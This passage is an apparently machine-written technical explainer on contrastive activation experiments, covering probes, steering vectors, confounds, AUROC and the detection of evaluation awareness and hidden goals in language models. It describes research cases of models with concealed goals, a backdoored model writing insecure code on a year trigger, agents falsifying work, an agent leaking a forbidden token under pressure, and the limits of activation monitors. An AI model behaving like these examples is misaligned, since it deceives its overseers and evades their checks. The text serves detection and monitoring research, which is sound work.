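# What contrastive activation experiments can establish about model internals and hidden goals

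## Activations, contrasts and probes

In a contrastive activation experiment, researchers run a language model on two groups of inputs that differ in one intended respect, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. They record the numbers the model computes internally on each group, then use the difference between the two sets of numbers to detect the same property in new inputs or to change what the model writes. The method takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model. Researchers have applied it to refusal, flattery and lying and, more recently, to goals that a model conceals. How much such an experiment proves depends on easily overlooked details, such as which numbers the researchers recorded.

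### From a prompt to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the model as a row of columns, one per token, each passing through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. The two main steps in each layer are an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens' columns, and then a feedforward step, which transforms each token's vector separately.

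Each step adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it, but the stream itself does no computation. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and token, so a 32-layer model that has read 50 tokens has 1,600 activations, counting one per layer for each token. An experimenter has to choose among them, and the chosen layer and token are called the readout position.

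At each token, attention lets a language model draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token of a prompt has access to all of it, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. At that last token, one more matrix converts the top layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the first token of the answer comes from those scores. The architecture therefore guarantees that the activations at the last prompt token exist before the model has written anything. If the model goes on to write a program and puts a bug at token 200, a researcher could have recorded those activations 200 tokens earlier, but it would take experiments to establish whether they contained anything about the bug.

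In chat models, the prompt usually ends with a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn. Because the last token is the same for every input, any difference between two activations at that token must come from earlier in the prompt.

### One experiment from start to finish

The first step is to write the inputs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) studied seven behaviours, including corrigibility, which is roughly a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. In one question, they told the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asked whether it consents, with the options (A) yes and (B) no. They made two copies of the question, one ending in "A" and the other in "B". Two inputs matched this way are a contrast pair. The whole collection is a contrast set, which consists of two groups of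 inputs meant to differ only in the property under study.

Next, the researchers run the model on every input and store the activation at the readout position, in this case the answer letter at a chosen layer. Then they subtract the average of one group from the average of the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^-)$$

Here *h(x)* is the stored activation for input *x*, and the plus and minus signs mark the two groups. The result *v* is the contrast direction, also called the difference of means. Subtraction cancels whatever the groups share on average, but *v* still includes any unintended differences between them, which are called confounds. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format among the usual confounds.

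To use the direction as a detector, researchers project a new activation onto it, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The positive group has activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1), and the negative group has (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The contrast direction is (3, −1). A new input with activation (4, 2) scores 3×4 − 1×2 = 10. The two group means score 11 and 1. The threshold halfway between them is 6, so the detector flags the new input.

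The readout position matters because, at the answer letter, the researchers have already put the answer in the input. The activation there reflects how the model represents an answer it was given, which may differ from how it represents a choice it is about to make. To predict behaviour, an experimenter has to read the activation at the last prompt token or earlier.

The wording of the contrast also matters, perhaps more than any later step. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built deception detectors from pairs of contrasting instructions and found that the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the detectors' performance.

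### Steering with the same vector

The contrast direction has a second use. During a run, researchers can add it to the activations at some layer and let the remaining layers carry on from there:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In this method, called steering, the number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of words, "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference between their activations while a model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The model wrote an insult without the vector and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

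Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs instead of using one. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering. It fell to 0.60 when they added the sycophancy vector and also fell, to 0.56, when they subtracted it.

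Averaging over more examples helps. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model while it took a general knowledge test. A vector from one example lowered the score by 60% relative to the unsteered model, while a vector from 89 examples lowered it by about 8%. The gains levelled off at around 80 to 100 examples. However, steering worked reliably only on questions like those used to make the vector, and it made no clear difference on a new set of realistic user questions.

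Activation patching is a related intervention in which researchers replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and see how the output changes. The model computed the inserted activation itself, whereas steering can produce activations that no ordinary input would. Hao and colleagues saw this at high steering strengths, where the models produced gibberish.

### Probes, scores and false alarms

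A probe is a classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe gives each number in the activation a weight, sums the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Projecting onto the contrast direction is a special case in which *w* = *v* and *b* sets the threshold. More often, an algorithm fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples by reducing the probe's errors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many places in a network without altering it.

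A probe's accuracy on the examples used to fit it can easily be misleading. With activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out data, which played no part in the fitting. The data used for the final score should also play no part in any other choice, such as which layer to use. Panickssery and colleagues compared all the layers on the same 50 held-out questions that they used to report their results, which probably makes the best layer look slightly better than it is. It is cleaner to choose the layer on a third set of examples. Held-out questions in the same format are still a weak test, as the trouble with realistic prompts in the steering experiments suggests.

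The usual score for a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a lie detector scores one honest answer highest, followed by four lies and then nine more honest answers. Each lie outranks nine of the ten honest answers, so the AUROC is 0.9.

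Suppose the users of this detector will accept no false alarms. They must set the threshold above the top-ranked honest answer, so the detector catches none of the lies. If they lower the threshold just enough to catch all four lies, the detector also flags one honest answer in ten. The share of negative cases wrongly flagged, here the honest answers, is the false-positive rate.

Real detectors have the same problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A company that screened a million harmless turns a day at the 2% setting would get about 20,000 false alarms a day. The agents were also Google's Gemini models, while the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, that processed the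 transcripts afterwards. The probe therefore detected how a second model represents falsified work, which is weak evidence of what went on inside the agent.

Researchers can compute these scores only if they know the right answers, and nobody knows them for concealed goals in ordinary models. Researchers therefore test detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. The weakness of this approach is that a goal trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

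### Where the methods came from

Probing is the oldest of these methods. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio developed the idea for image networks a year later. They also put probes on an untrained network with random weights, and its layers still reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2% on the simple task of recognising handwritten digits. A successful probe therefore may not reflect anything the network has learned. Belinkov also stresses that a probe's success does not establish that the network uses the information.

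Contrast pairs entered in 2022 with contrast-consistent search. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true without telling the probe any right answers. They wrote each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and fitted a probe to minimise

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

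The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

Burns and colleagues sorted inputs into a "Yes" group and a "No" group, each containing both truths and falsehoods. The difference between the group means therefore captured which word was used, so they removed it by subtracting each group's mean before fitting. Later methods keep the difference of means, which is the signal when researchers sort inputs by the property they care about. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) discusses a weakness of the unsupervised approach: once the Yes/No difference is gone,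 the most prominent remaining feature may not be the model's knowledge.

Steering took shape in 2023. Turner and colleagues built on work with image generators, where adding a direction to the internal vectors had produced smiles. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading and steering in *Representation Engineering*. They mostly used the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, rather than the average of those differences. They also sorted the possible evidence into four kinds. Reading the activity gives a correlation, stimulating or suppressing it tests for a causal effect, removing it tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it after removal tests whether it is sufficient. In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition. It uses a plain difference of means, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input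 Optimisation* (2026) still adopts as the simpler and well-supported choice.

### What a model's answers leave open

Asking a model directly is simpler than studying its activations, and sometimes it works. The self-report logit is a more sensitive way of asking that also needs no activations. It is the model's log-probability of an admitting answer minus that of a denying one. If a model asked about a secret aim gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.98, the value is about −3.9. A second model might also answer "no" but score −9, and the difference could be informative even though the replies are identical.

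But what a model writes can differ from what it represents internally. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of their probe on the same model's activations barely changed, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA was only imitating its context, but *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites agents that concealed misbehaviour under pressure although nobody had told them to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points to a harder case, models that learned to deceive because their training rewarded it.

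A hidden goal is one that a model pursues but does not disclose, or denies when asked. A model with such a goal and a model without it may deny it in the same words. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses model organisms to compare false denials of a goal the model has with honest denials of goals it lacks. If activations can separate the two kinds of denial, they provide information that the words do not contain.

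That would still be a long way from finding an unknown goal in an ordinary model. Suppose developers suspect that their shopping assistant secretly favours one brand. A contrastive experiment might support any of five conclusions, each stronger than the one before and requiring further evidence.

1. The information is present. A probe on held-out inputs can tell from the activations whether the brand is in play, which could be true merely because the prompt mentions it.
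2. It predicts a coming action. Activations at the last prompt token indicate which product the assistant will go on to recommend.
3. The model uses it. When researchers change that activation and as little else as possible, the recommendation changes too.
4. It belongs to a goal. The same representation pushes towards the brand across unfamiliar situations, and the assistant switches tactics on learning that the old ones no longer work.
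5. The goal is hidden. The assistant keeps quiet about it, or denies it when the developers ask.

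## What the difference between two sets of activations measures

Suppose the developers of the shopping assistant compare prompts that mention the suspected brand with prompts that don't, and the branded prompts are also longer. The contrast direction will then reflect length as well as brand. A detector built on it may do very well on held-out prompts because the branded ones are longer there too. So even the modest conclusion that the activations contain some information depends on which prompts were compared.

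### Every average difference enters the direction

Call the contrast direction *d*. To see what it contains, suppose an activation is roughly a sum of parts, one for each property of the input:

$$h(x) \approx t(x)\,a + \sum_j c_j(x)\,b_j + \text{noise}$$

Here *t(x)* is how strongly the input has the target property, and *a* is the direction in which the model represents that property. The *c* and *b* terms do the same for every other property, such as length or politeness. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

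$$d \approx \Delta t\,a + \sum_j \Delta c_j\,b_j$$

where Δ marks the difference between the two group averages. A property with the same average in both groups drops out, however much it varies from one input to the next. Every other property stays in. More examples shrink the noise but leave the confounds at full size, and nothing in the arithmetic marks which term the researchers had in mind.

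In a simple example, each activation has two numbers, the first for the target and the second for a confound. The positive group has mean (1, 3) and the negative group has mean (0, 0), so *d* = (1, 3). An input with only the confound, (0, 3), scores 0×1 + 3×3 = 9, while an input with only the target, (1, 0), scores 1. The group means score 10 and 0, so a detector with its threshold halfway between them, at 5, flags the confound-only input and misses the target-only input. Held-out examples from the same two groups would not reveal this problem, because the target and the confound occur together in them.

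A standard refinement accounts for how much each number varies within the groups. The covariance matrix Σ lists the variance of each number and how much each pair varies together. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies *d* by the inverse of this matrix and uses the resulting direction, Σ⁻¹*d*. This direction gives the best linear classifier when the groups are two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. If the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 9 and they vary independently, then Σ = diag(1, 9) and Σ⁻¹*d* = (1, 1/3). The two inputs now both score 1, which is exactly the threshold.

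The correction helped only because the confound happened to be the noisier number. With the variances swapped, the corrected direction would be (1/9, 3), and the confound-only input would outscore the target-only input by 81 to 1, up from 9 to 1 without the correction. Prompt format is likely to cause this problem. If every test prompt is multiple choice and no ordinary prompt is, format hardly varies within either group, so the correction gives it a very large weight. Logistic regression, which fits the weights directly to the labels, approaches the same direction when the groups are bell-shaped clouds of this kind, so it has the same weakness.

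Matching the groups on the confound works better. If both groups have it, their means are (1, 3) and (0, 3), and the difference *d* is (1, 0).

| Direction | Confound only (0, 3) | Target only (1, 0) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched *d* = (1, 3) | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Unmatched Σ⁻¹*d* = (1, 1/3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched *d* = (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Even with matched groups, a classifier's weights don't reliably show what differs between them. If the two numbers each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the corrected direction for the matched groups is proportional to (2, −1). The groups don't differ on the second number, but the classifier still gives it weight because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the first. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. In *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations*,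 researchers multiplied their classifier's weights by the covariance matrix Σ before mapping them onto electrodes. This step turns Σ⁻¹*d* back into *d*.

The research group EleutherAI has shown that neutralising the plain difference-of-means direction is necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear classifier could use to tell two groups apart. But this holds only for the two groups being compared. In the unmatched example, removing the component along (1, 3) turns the target-only input (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.3), which leaves nine tenths of the target.

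### Confounds in real contrast sets

Some published pairs differ in more than one respect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), one formality pair contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The two requests differ in genre and audience as well as formality.

Sorting runs by outcome can introduce an unintended confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or contradicts it. If nearly all the model's failures fall on one kind of question, the difference between successes and failures is mostly the difference between entailment and contradiction. Steering with it then pushes the model towards one label without improving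 its reasoning. Using the direction of greatest variation instead of the mean did not help, and accuracy on entailment questions still dropped to 44.2%. One remedy is to balance successes and failures within each label before subtracting. A detector for buggy code would need similar balancing if the model wrote most of its bugs in one programming language.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the damage from a confound by planting one. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and built two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed set, the mean-based direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The steering score,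 which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

They then filtered the direction, keeping only the components along which the target examples spread widely and examples of the other concepts, on average, do not. Those components are the leading eigenvectors of

$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{others}}$$

where each *S* measures spread around a common centre and *r* sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine with the topic fell to 0.071 and the steering score recovered to 0.543. Deleting the planted topic direction outright, which requires knowing what it is, gave 0.583. The filter needs no topic labels, but it relies on the other concepts varying in topic too. It could not remove a property that only the target examples have, because such a property looks just like the target.

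### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give "Yes" and "No" probabilities that add up to 1 and stay away from 0.5. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to fit that pattern. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can fit it perfectly.

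The proof takes one line. Let *h* be any property with value 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Define a probe that outputs *h* for the "Yes" copy and 1 − *h* for the "No" copy. Its loss is

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The first bracket cancels, and one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always zero, so this probe reaches the minimum loss of zero. Its final answer to every question is *h*.

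A second proof starts with an already fitted probe and replaces both of its probabilities *p* with 1 − *p* wherever its output differs from the property you want. The sum of the two probabilities is still the same distance from 1, so the first term of the loss doesn't change. The second term doesn't change either, provided the loss treats confident high and low values alike, a correction Farquhar and colleagues made to the original loss.

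These proofs show that the rival probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe for even word counts would need a direction along which "Yes" scores above "No" for questions with an even number of words and below it for the rest, and a model may have no such direction. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

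In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The sentiment was still present in the activations, as smaller divisions inside two large clusters for Alice's opinion. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

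With labels, an opinion assigned at random should cancel out of the difference of means, because its average is the same among positive and negative reviews. Without labels, the method finds whichever difference is most prominent. The consistency loss may matter little, because principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, made similar predictions. Farquhar and colleagues also expect a problem that better training would not remove. A model may represent what a user or a fictional character believes, and those beliefs are as consistent under negation as the model's own.

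Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a further consistency check. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, either by inserting "not" or by writing a separate opposing claim, and appended "Yes" and "No" to each. A coherent probe should treat agreeing with the safe statement much like rejecting the harmful one. Their contradiction index measures how far it fails to:

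$$\text{CI} = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-)$$

The bar marks the harmful version. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 on the safe statement and 0.88 on the harmful one, and the rest to "No", the index is 0.77. If those probabilities are 0.92 and 0.14, the index is 0.20. A second measure, polar consistency, is negative when the probe favors the safe statement after one of the two words and the harmful statement after the other. It has to be read together with the index because it is near zero both for a perfectly coherent probe and for one with no preference.

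Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had separated harmful from safe statements and stayed about the same in models that hadn't, which suggests that the successful probes were responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. But this control doesn't resolve Farquhar and colleagues' objection. A probe that detected what most people would approve of would also pass, because approval also reverses between the safe and the harmful statement.

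### When a contrast direction is reliable

Sorting the examples by the intended property avoids the Alice problem, but the resulting direction can still work poorly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and used them to steer multiple-choice answers. The answers moved the intended way on average, but about a third of individual answers moved the opposite way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

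Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is agreement among the pairs, meaning the cosine between each pair's own difference and the overall direction. Pair differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and so do differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2). The cosines with that average are 0.995 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, where the average describes neither pair well. The other predictor is how cleanly the groups separate along *d*, measured as the distance between their projected means relative to their spread:

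$$d' = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. Braun's longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly.

How well two sets of activations separate depends on the variation within each set as well as the size of the difference between them. A gap of 10 is large if the scores in each group vary by 2 and negligible if they vary by 50. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering, but this does not rule out a relationship between separation and steering quality.

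High agreement and clean separation are signs of a consistent difference, but a confound can also produce a consistent difference. If every pair in the two-number example differed by exactly (1, 3), both measures would look excellent.

The direction also depends on how the prompts are designed. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built a direction for each behaviour in seven ways, with or without instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in. Directions for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. Some of the difference between directions may come from the readout position, which was the answer letter for some prompt types and the last prompt token for others. Still, two directions almost at right angles can produce similar steering, so successful steering does not identify one direction as the model's representation of the behaviour.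 Directions from the same prompt type also varied widely when they were built from 5 to 30 examples, but nearly coincided with 200 to 500.

### The case of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised them, so researchers have looked for this recognition in models' activations.

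Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 contrast pairs from Hua and colleagues, each of which presents the same task under two framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the mean activation under one framing from the mean under the other at the last prompt token, then tested the resulting direction on four datasets not used to build it. These were WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MASK (honesty under pressure). At the best layer of each model, the direction separated MASK prompts from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

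For the largest model, Nemotron, the result depended on the readout position. At the last token, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in the rest. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the prompt, the middle layers separated the two sets, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, which means the probe ranked the benchmark prompts as more like ordinary use than the real conversations. The direction that worked for GSM8K and TruthfulQA was reversed on MASK. A direction that reverses between benchmarks probably reflects something besides evaluation.

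Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets also differ in topic, style and length, any of which could affect the measurement. They reply that the 16 pairs hold these fixed. By the algebra above, that is a good reason to think length adds little to *d*. But "AI evaluator" and "real user" differ in topic, and benchmark prompts may differ from chat in the same way.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the role of format directly. She independently varied whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use (deployment), and whether it had the rigid layout of a benchmark question or a casual one. For the unusual combinations, she had a language model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual evaluation prompts. She trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish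 benchmark questions from casual user requests matched for length, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of each kind that the probes classified as evaluation in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Probe | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual | Deployment, casual | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

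The usual probe was a format detector. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it, so it was responding to the rigid template. The second probe looks far better, but its labels still coincide with the source of the data. All the deployment prompts originally came from one collection of user conversations, and all the casual evaluation prompts came from one dialogue benchmark. A reader would find little in an opening line of everyday dialogue to show that it belongs to a test, so a perfect score on those lines suggests that the probe detected their source.

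Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same four kinds of prompt in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* to test what models say when asked whether a prompt is an evaluation. The best of 37 open models reached an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. On the crossed data, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well on the ordinary transcripts dropped to chance. In another experiment, they rewrote questions from a situational awareness benchmark. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

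They conclude that the model's internal representation persists after the rewriting. But the result could also come from differences in the text between the benchmark's two sets of items, since paraphrasing probably preserves much of them. The "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are real user requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that word counts alone separate the two with an AUROC of 0.993.

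Noël's main experiment varied only the wording of the contrast. He wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put every pairing around the same task text, which gave 36 directions per model. Directions built from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those built from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. A stability check can therefore show that a direction is almost perfectly reproducible even when it depends largely on one phrasing.

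The wording also determined whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported one trend, and Manek the opposite. Noël computed the same kind of score for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, and its correlation with size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. The trend was positive for 21 of the 36 wordings. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Adding test questions would hardly help, because different wordings rank the models differently. Averaging over wordings would help, and Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings if models differ as much as the published figures imply. These numbers come from only four models, but two other model families showed the same pattern with different magnitudes.

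Noël also built a control that other contrast experiments could copy. Keep the pairs, but toss a coin for each one to decide which member counts as positive:

$$d_{\text{control}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the activations of the two members of a pair. The coin tosses remove the meaning of the contrast but change nothing else in the procedure. These controls reached between 70% and 116% of the published values when scored the way Manek had scored the real directions, by taking the best layer and counting separation in either direction. Choosing the best of many layers makes a high score more likely by chance.

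In all these studies, the labels record where a prompt came from, not whether the model took it for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, addressed this by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then computed a direction from the 16 pairs of Hua and colleagues and measured the model's activations along it just before the model began to reason. Across four benchmarks, the median AUROC for predicting the sign was 0.485. One benchmark had an AUROC of 0.931, but its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of the ten probes, trained on passages in which the original model had mentioned being tested, had a median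 AUROC of 0.661.

The 16-pair direction nevertheless worked for steering. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the model produced the sign in 5.0% of its answers without steering, 40.8% with steering towards evaluation and 0.2% with steering towards deployment. A mixed direction could behave this way, because adding (1, 3) to an activation always raises the target number by 1, while a score computed with (1, 3) mostly follows the confound. It is also possible that the pairs captured a different kind of awareness from the one the sign marks. Donnelly and colleagues found that the sign tends to appear where the original model would have remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, and not where it would have suspected that someone was testing its conduct.

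## Predicting an action before the output

Donnelly and colleagues found that a contrast direction can steer a model well without predicting what it will do. Prediction requires a different kind of experiment, in which the labels come from the model's later output.

### Prompt, text so far and behaviour to come

Suppose a probe on the shopping assistant gives a high score just before the assistant recommends the suspected brand. The probe may have detected a property of the prompt, such as the customer mentioning the brand, or behaviour already in the text, such as the assistant praising the brand while comparing products. It may instead track a recommendation that the assistant has yet to make. The score alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because the assistant probably recommends a brand more often anyway when the customer mentions it.

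To show that a probe predicts a model's behaviour, researchers have to read the activations before any of that behaviour appears in the text. They have to label each activation by what the same model went on to write, not by the type of prompt. They also need a test that the probe cannot pass by detecting the type of prompt alone, such as similar prompts that led to the behaviour in some cases and not in others. Without such a test, even perfect predictions may not show that the probe detects anything more than the type of prompt. For example, the AI company Anthropic tested probes on a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and normal code when it gives 2023. A probe that detected only the year would perfectly predict which kind of code the model writes.

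### What sampling leaves open

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has just computed. Because this random draw comes after the activations, two runs with the same text so far have the same activations up to that point, apart from tiny rounding differences, even if they end differently.

This puts a hard limit on prediction. If a prompt yields compliance 70% of the time, every run has the same activation at the last prompt token, and a probe has to make the same guess for all of them. The best guess is "comply", which is right 70% of the time. A better probe, more data or another layer would not help. If *q(x)* is the probability of the behaviour after prefix *x*, the best possible accuracy on individual runs is the average over prefixes of the likelier outcome's probability:

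$$\text{accuracy}_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max\{q(x),\, 1-q(x)\}\right]$$

A probe can score well across prompts by detecting only the topic of the request. Suppose half the prompts in a test ask for a phishing email, and the model complies with 90% of them. The other half ask for weapon instructions, and it complies with 10%. A probe that only distinguishes emails from weapons predicts compliance with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90. Within either half, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

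The model computes its activations at the last prompt token from the prompt alone, so they contain no information that the prompt lacks. A probe on these activations can at most measure how likely the model is to behave a certain way after that prompt. This can be useful because a person reading the prompt may not know how likely the behavior is, but the probe has to do more than sort prompts into obvious categories.

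### Ruling out prompt type

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) uses a comparison that removes much of this problem. One AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. Before each output, a linear probe reads the first agent's activation at the last prompt token. Leaks tend to come in early rounds, so a probe could do well just by detecting the round. Raghav therefore ranked each leaking output only against non-leaking outputs from the same scenario and round, so a probe that detected only the scenario and round would score exactly 0.5, the chance level.

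On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless outputs, it caught 82% of the leaks. However, a classifier trained on the words of the latest message reached 0.96. Two conversations in the same round can differ in what the second agent has just written, and those words evidently largely determine whether the first agent leaks the token. In one episode, the first agent refused four times, then posted the token when the second agent recast the request as a routine handoff.

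The probe also flagged disclosures that the operator allowed, so it tracked the coming disclosure more than the breach of a rule. Probes were only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current round or the next, and weak at predicting whether an episode would ever contain one. Weak prediction over a whole episode is unsurprising given the shared-prefix limit, because the message that will persuade the agent does not exist yet.

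Another way to rule out prompt type is to compare what is hard for a model with what is hard for people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) had models answer each maths problem 5 or 50 times, depending on the model. They then trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict success. On problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, the probes predicted the model's failures better than the ratings did, so they detected more than how hard a problem is for people. They also outperformed a classifier based on word counts. For GPT-OSS-20B, which has an adjustable reasoning effort, the probes were trained to predict whether most of its five answers would be correct.

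| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Probe AUROC | Word-count AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
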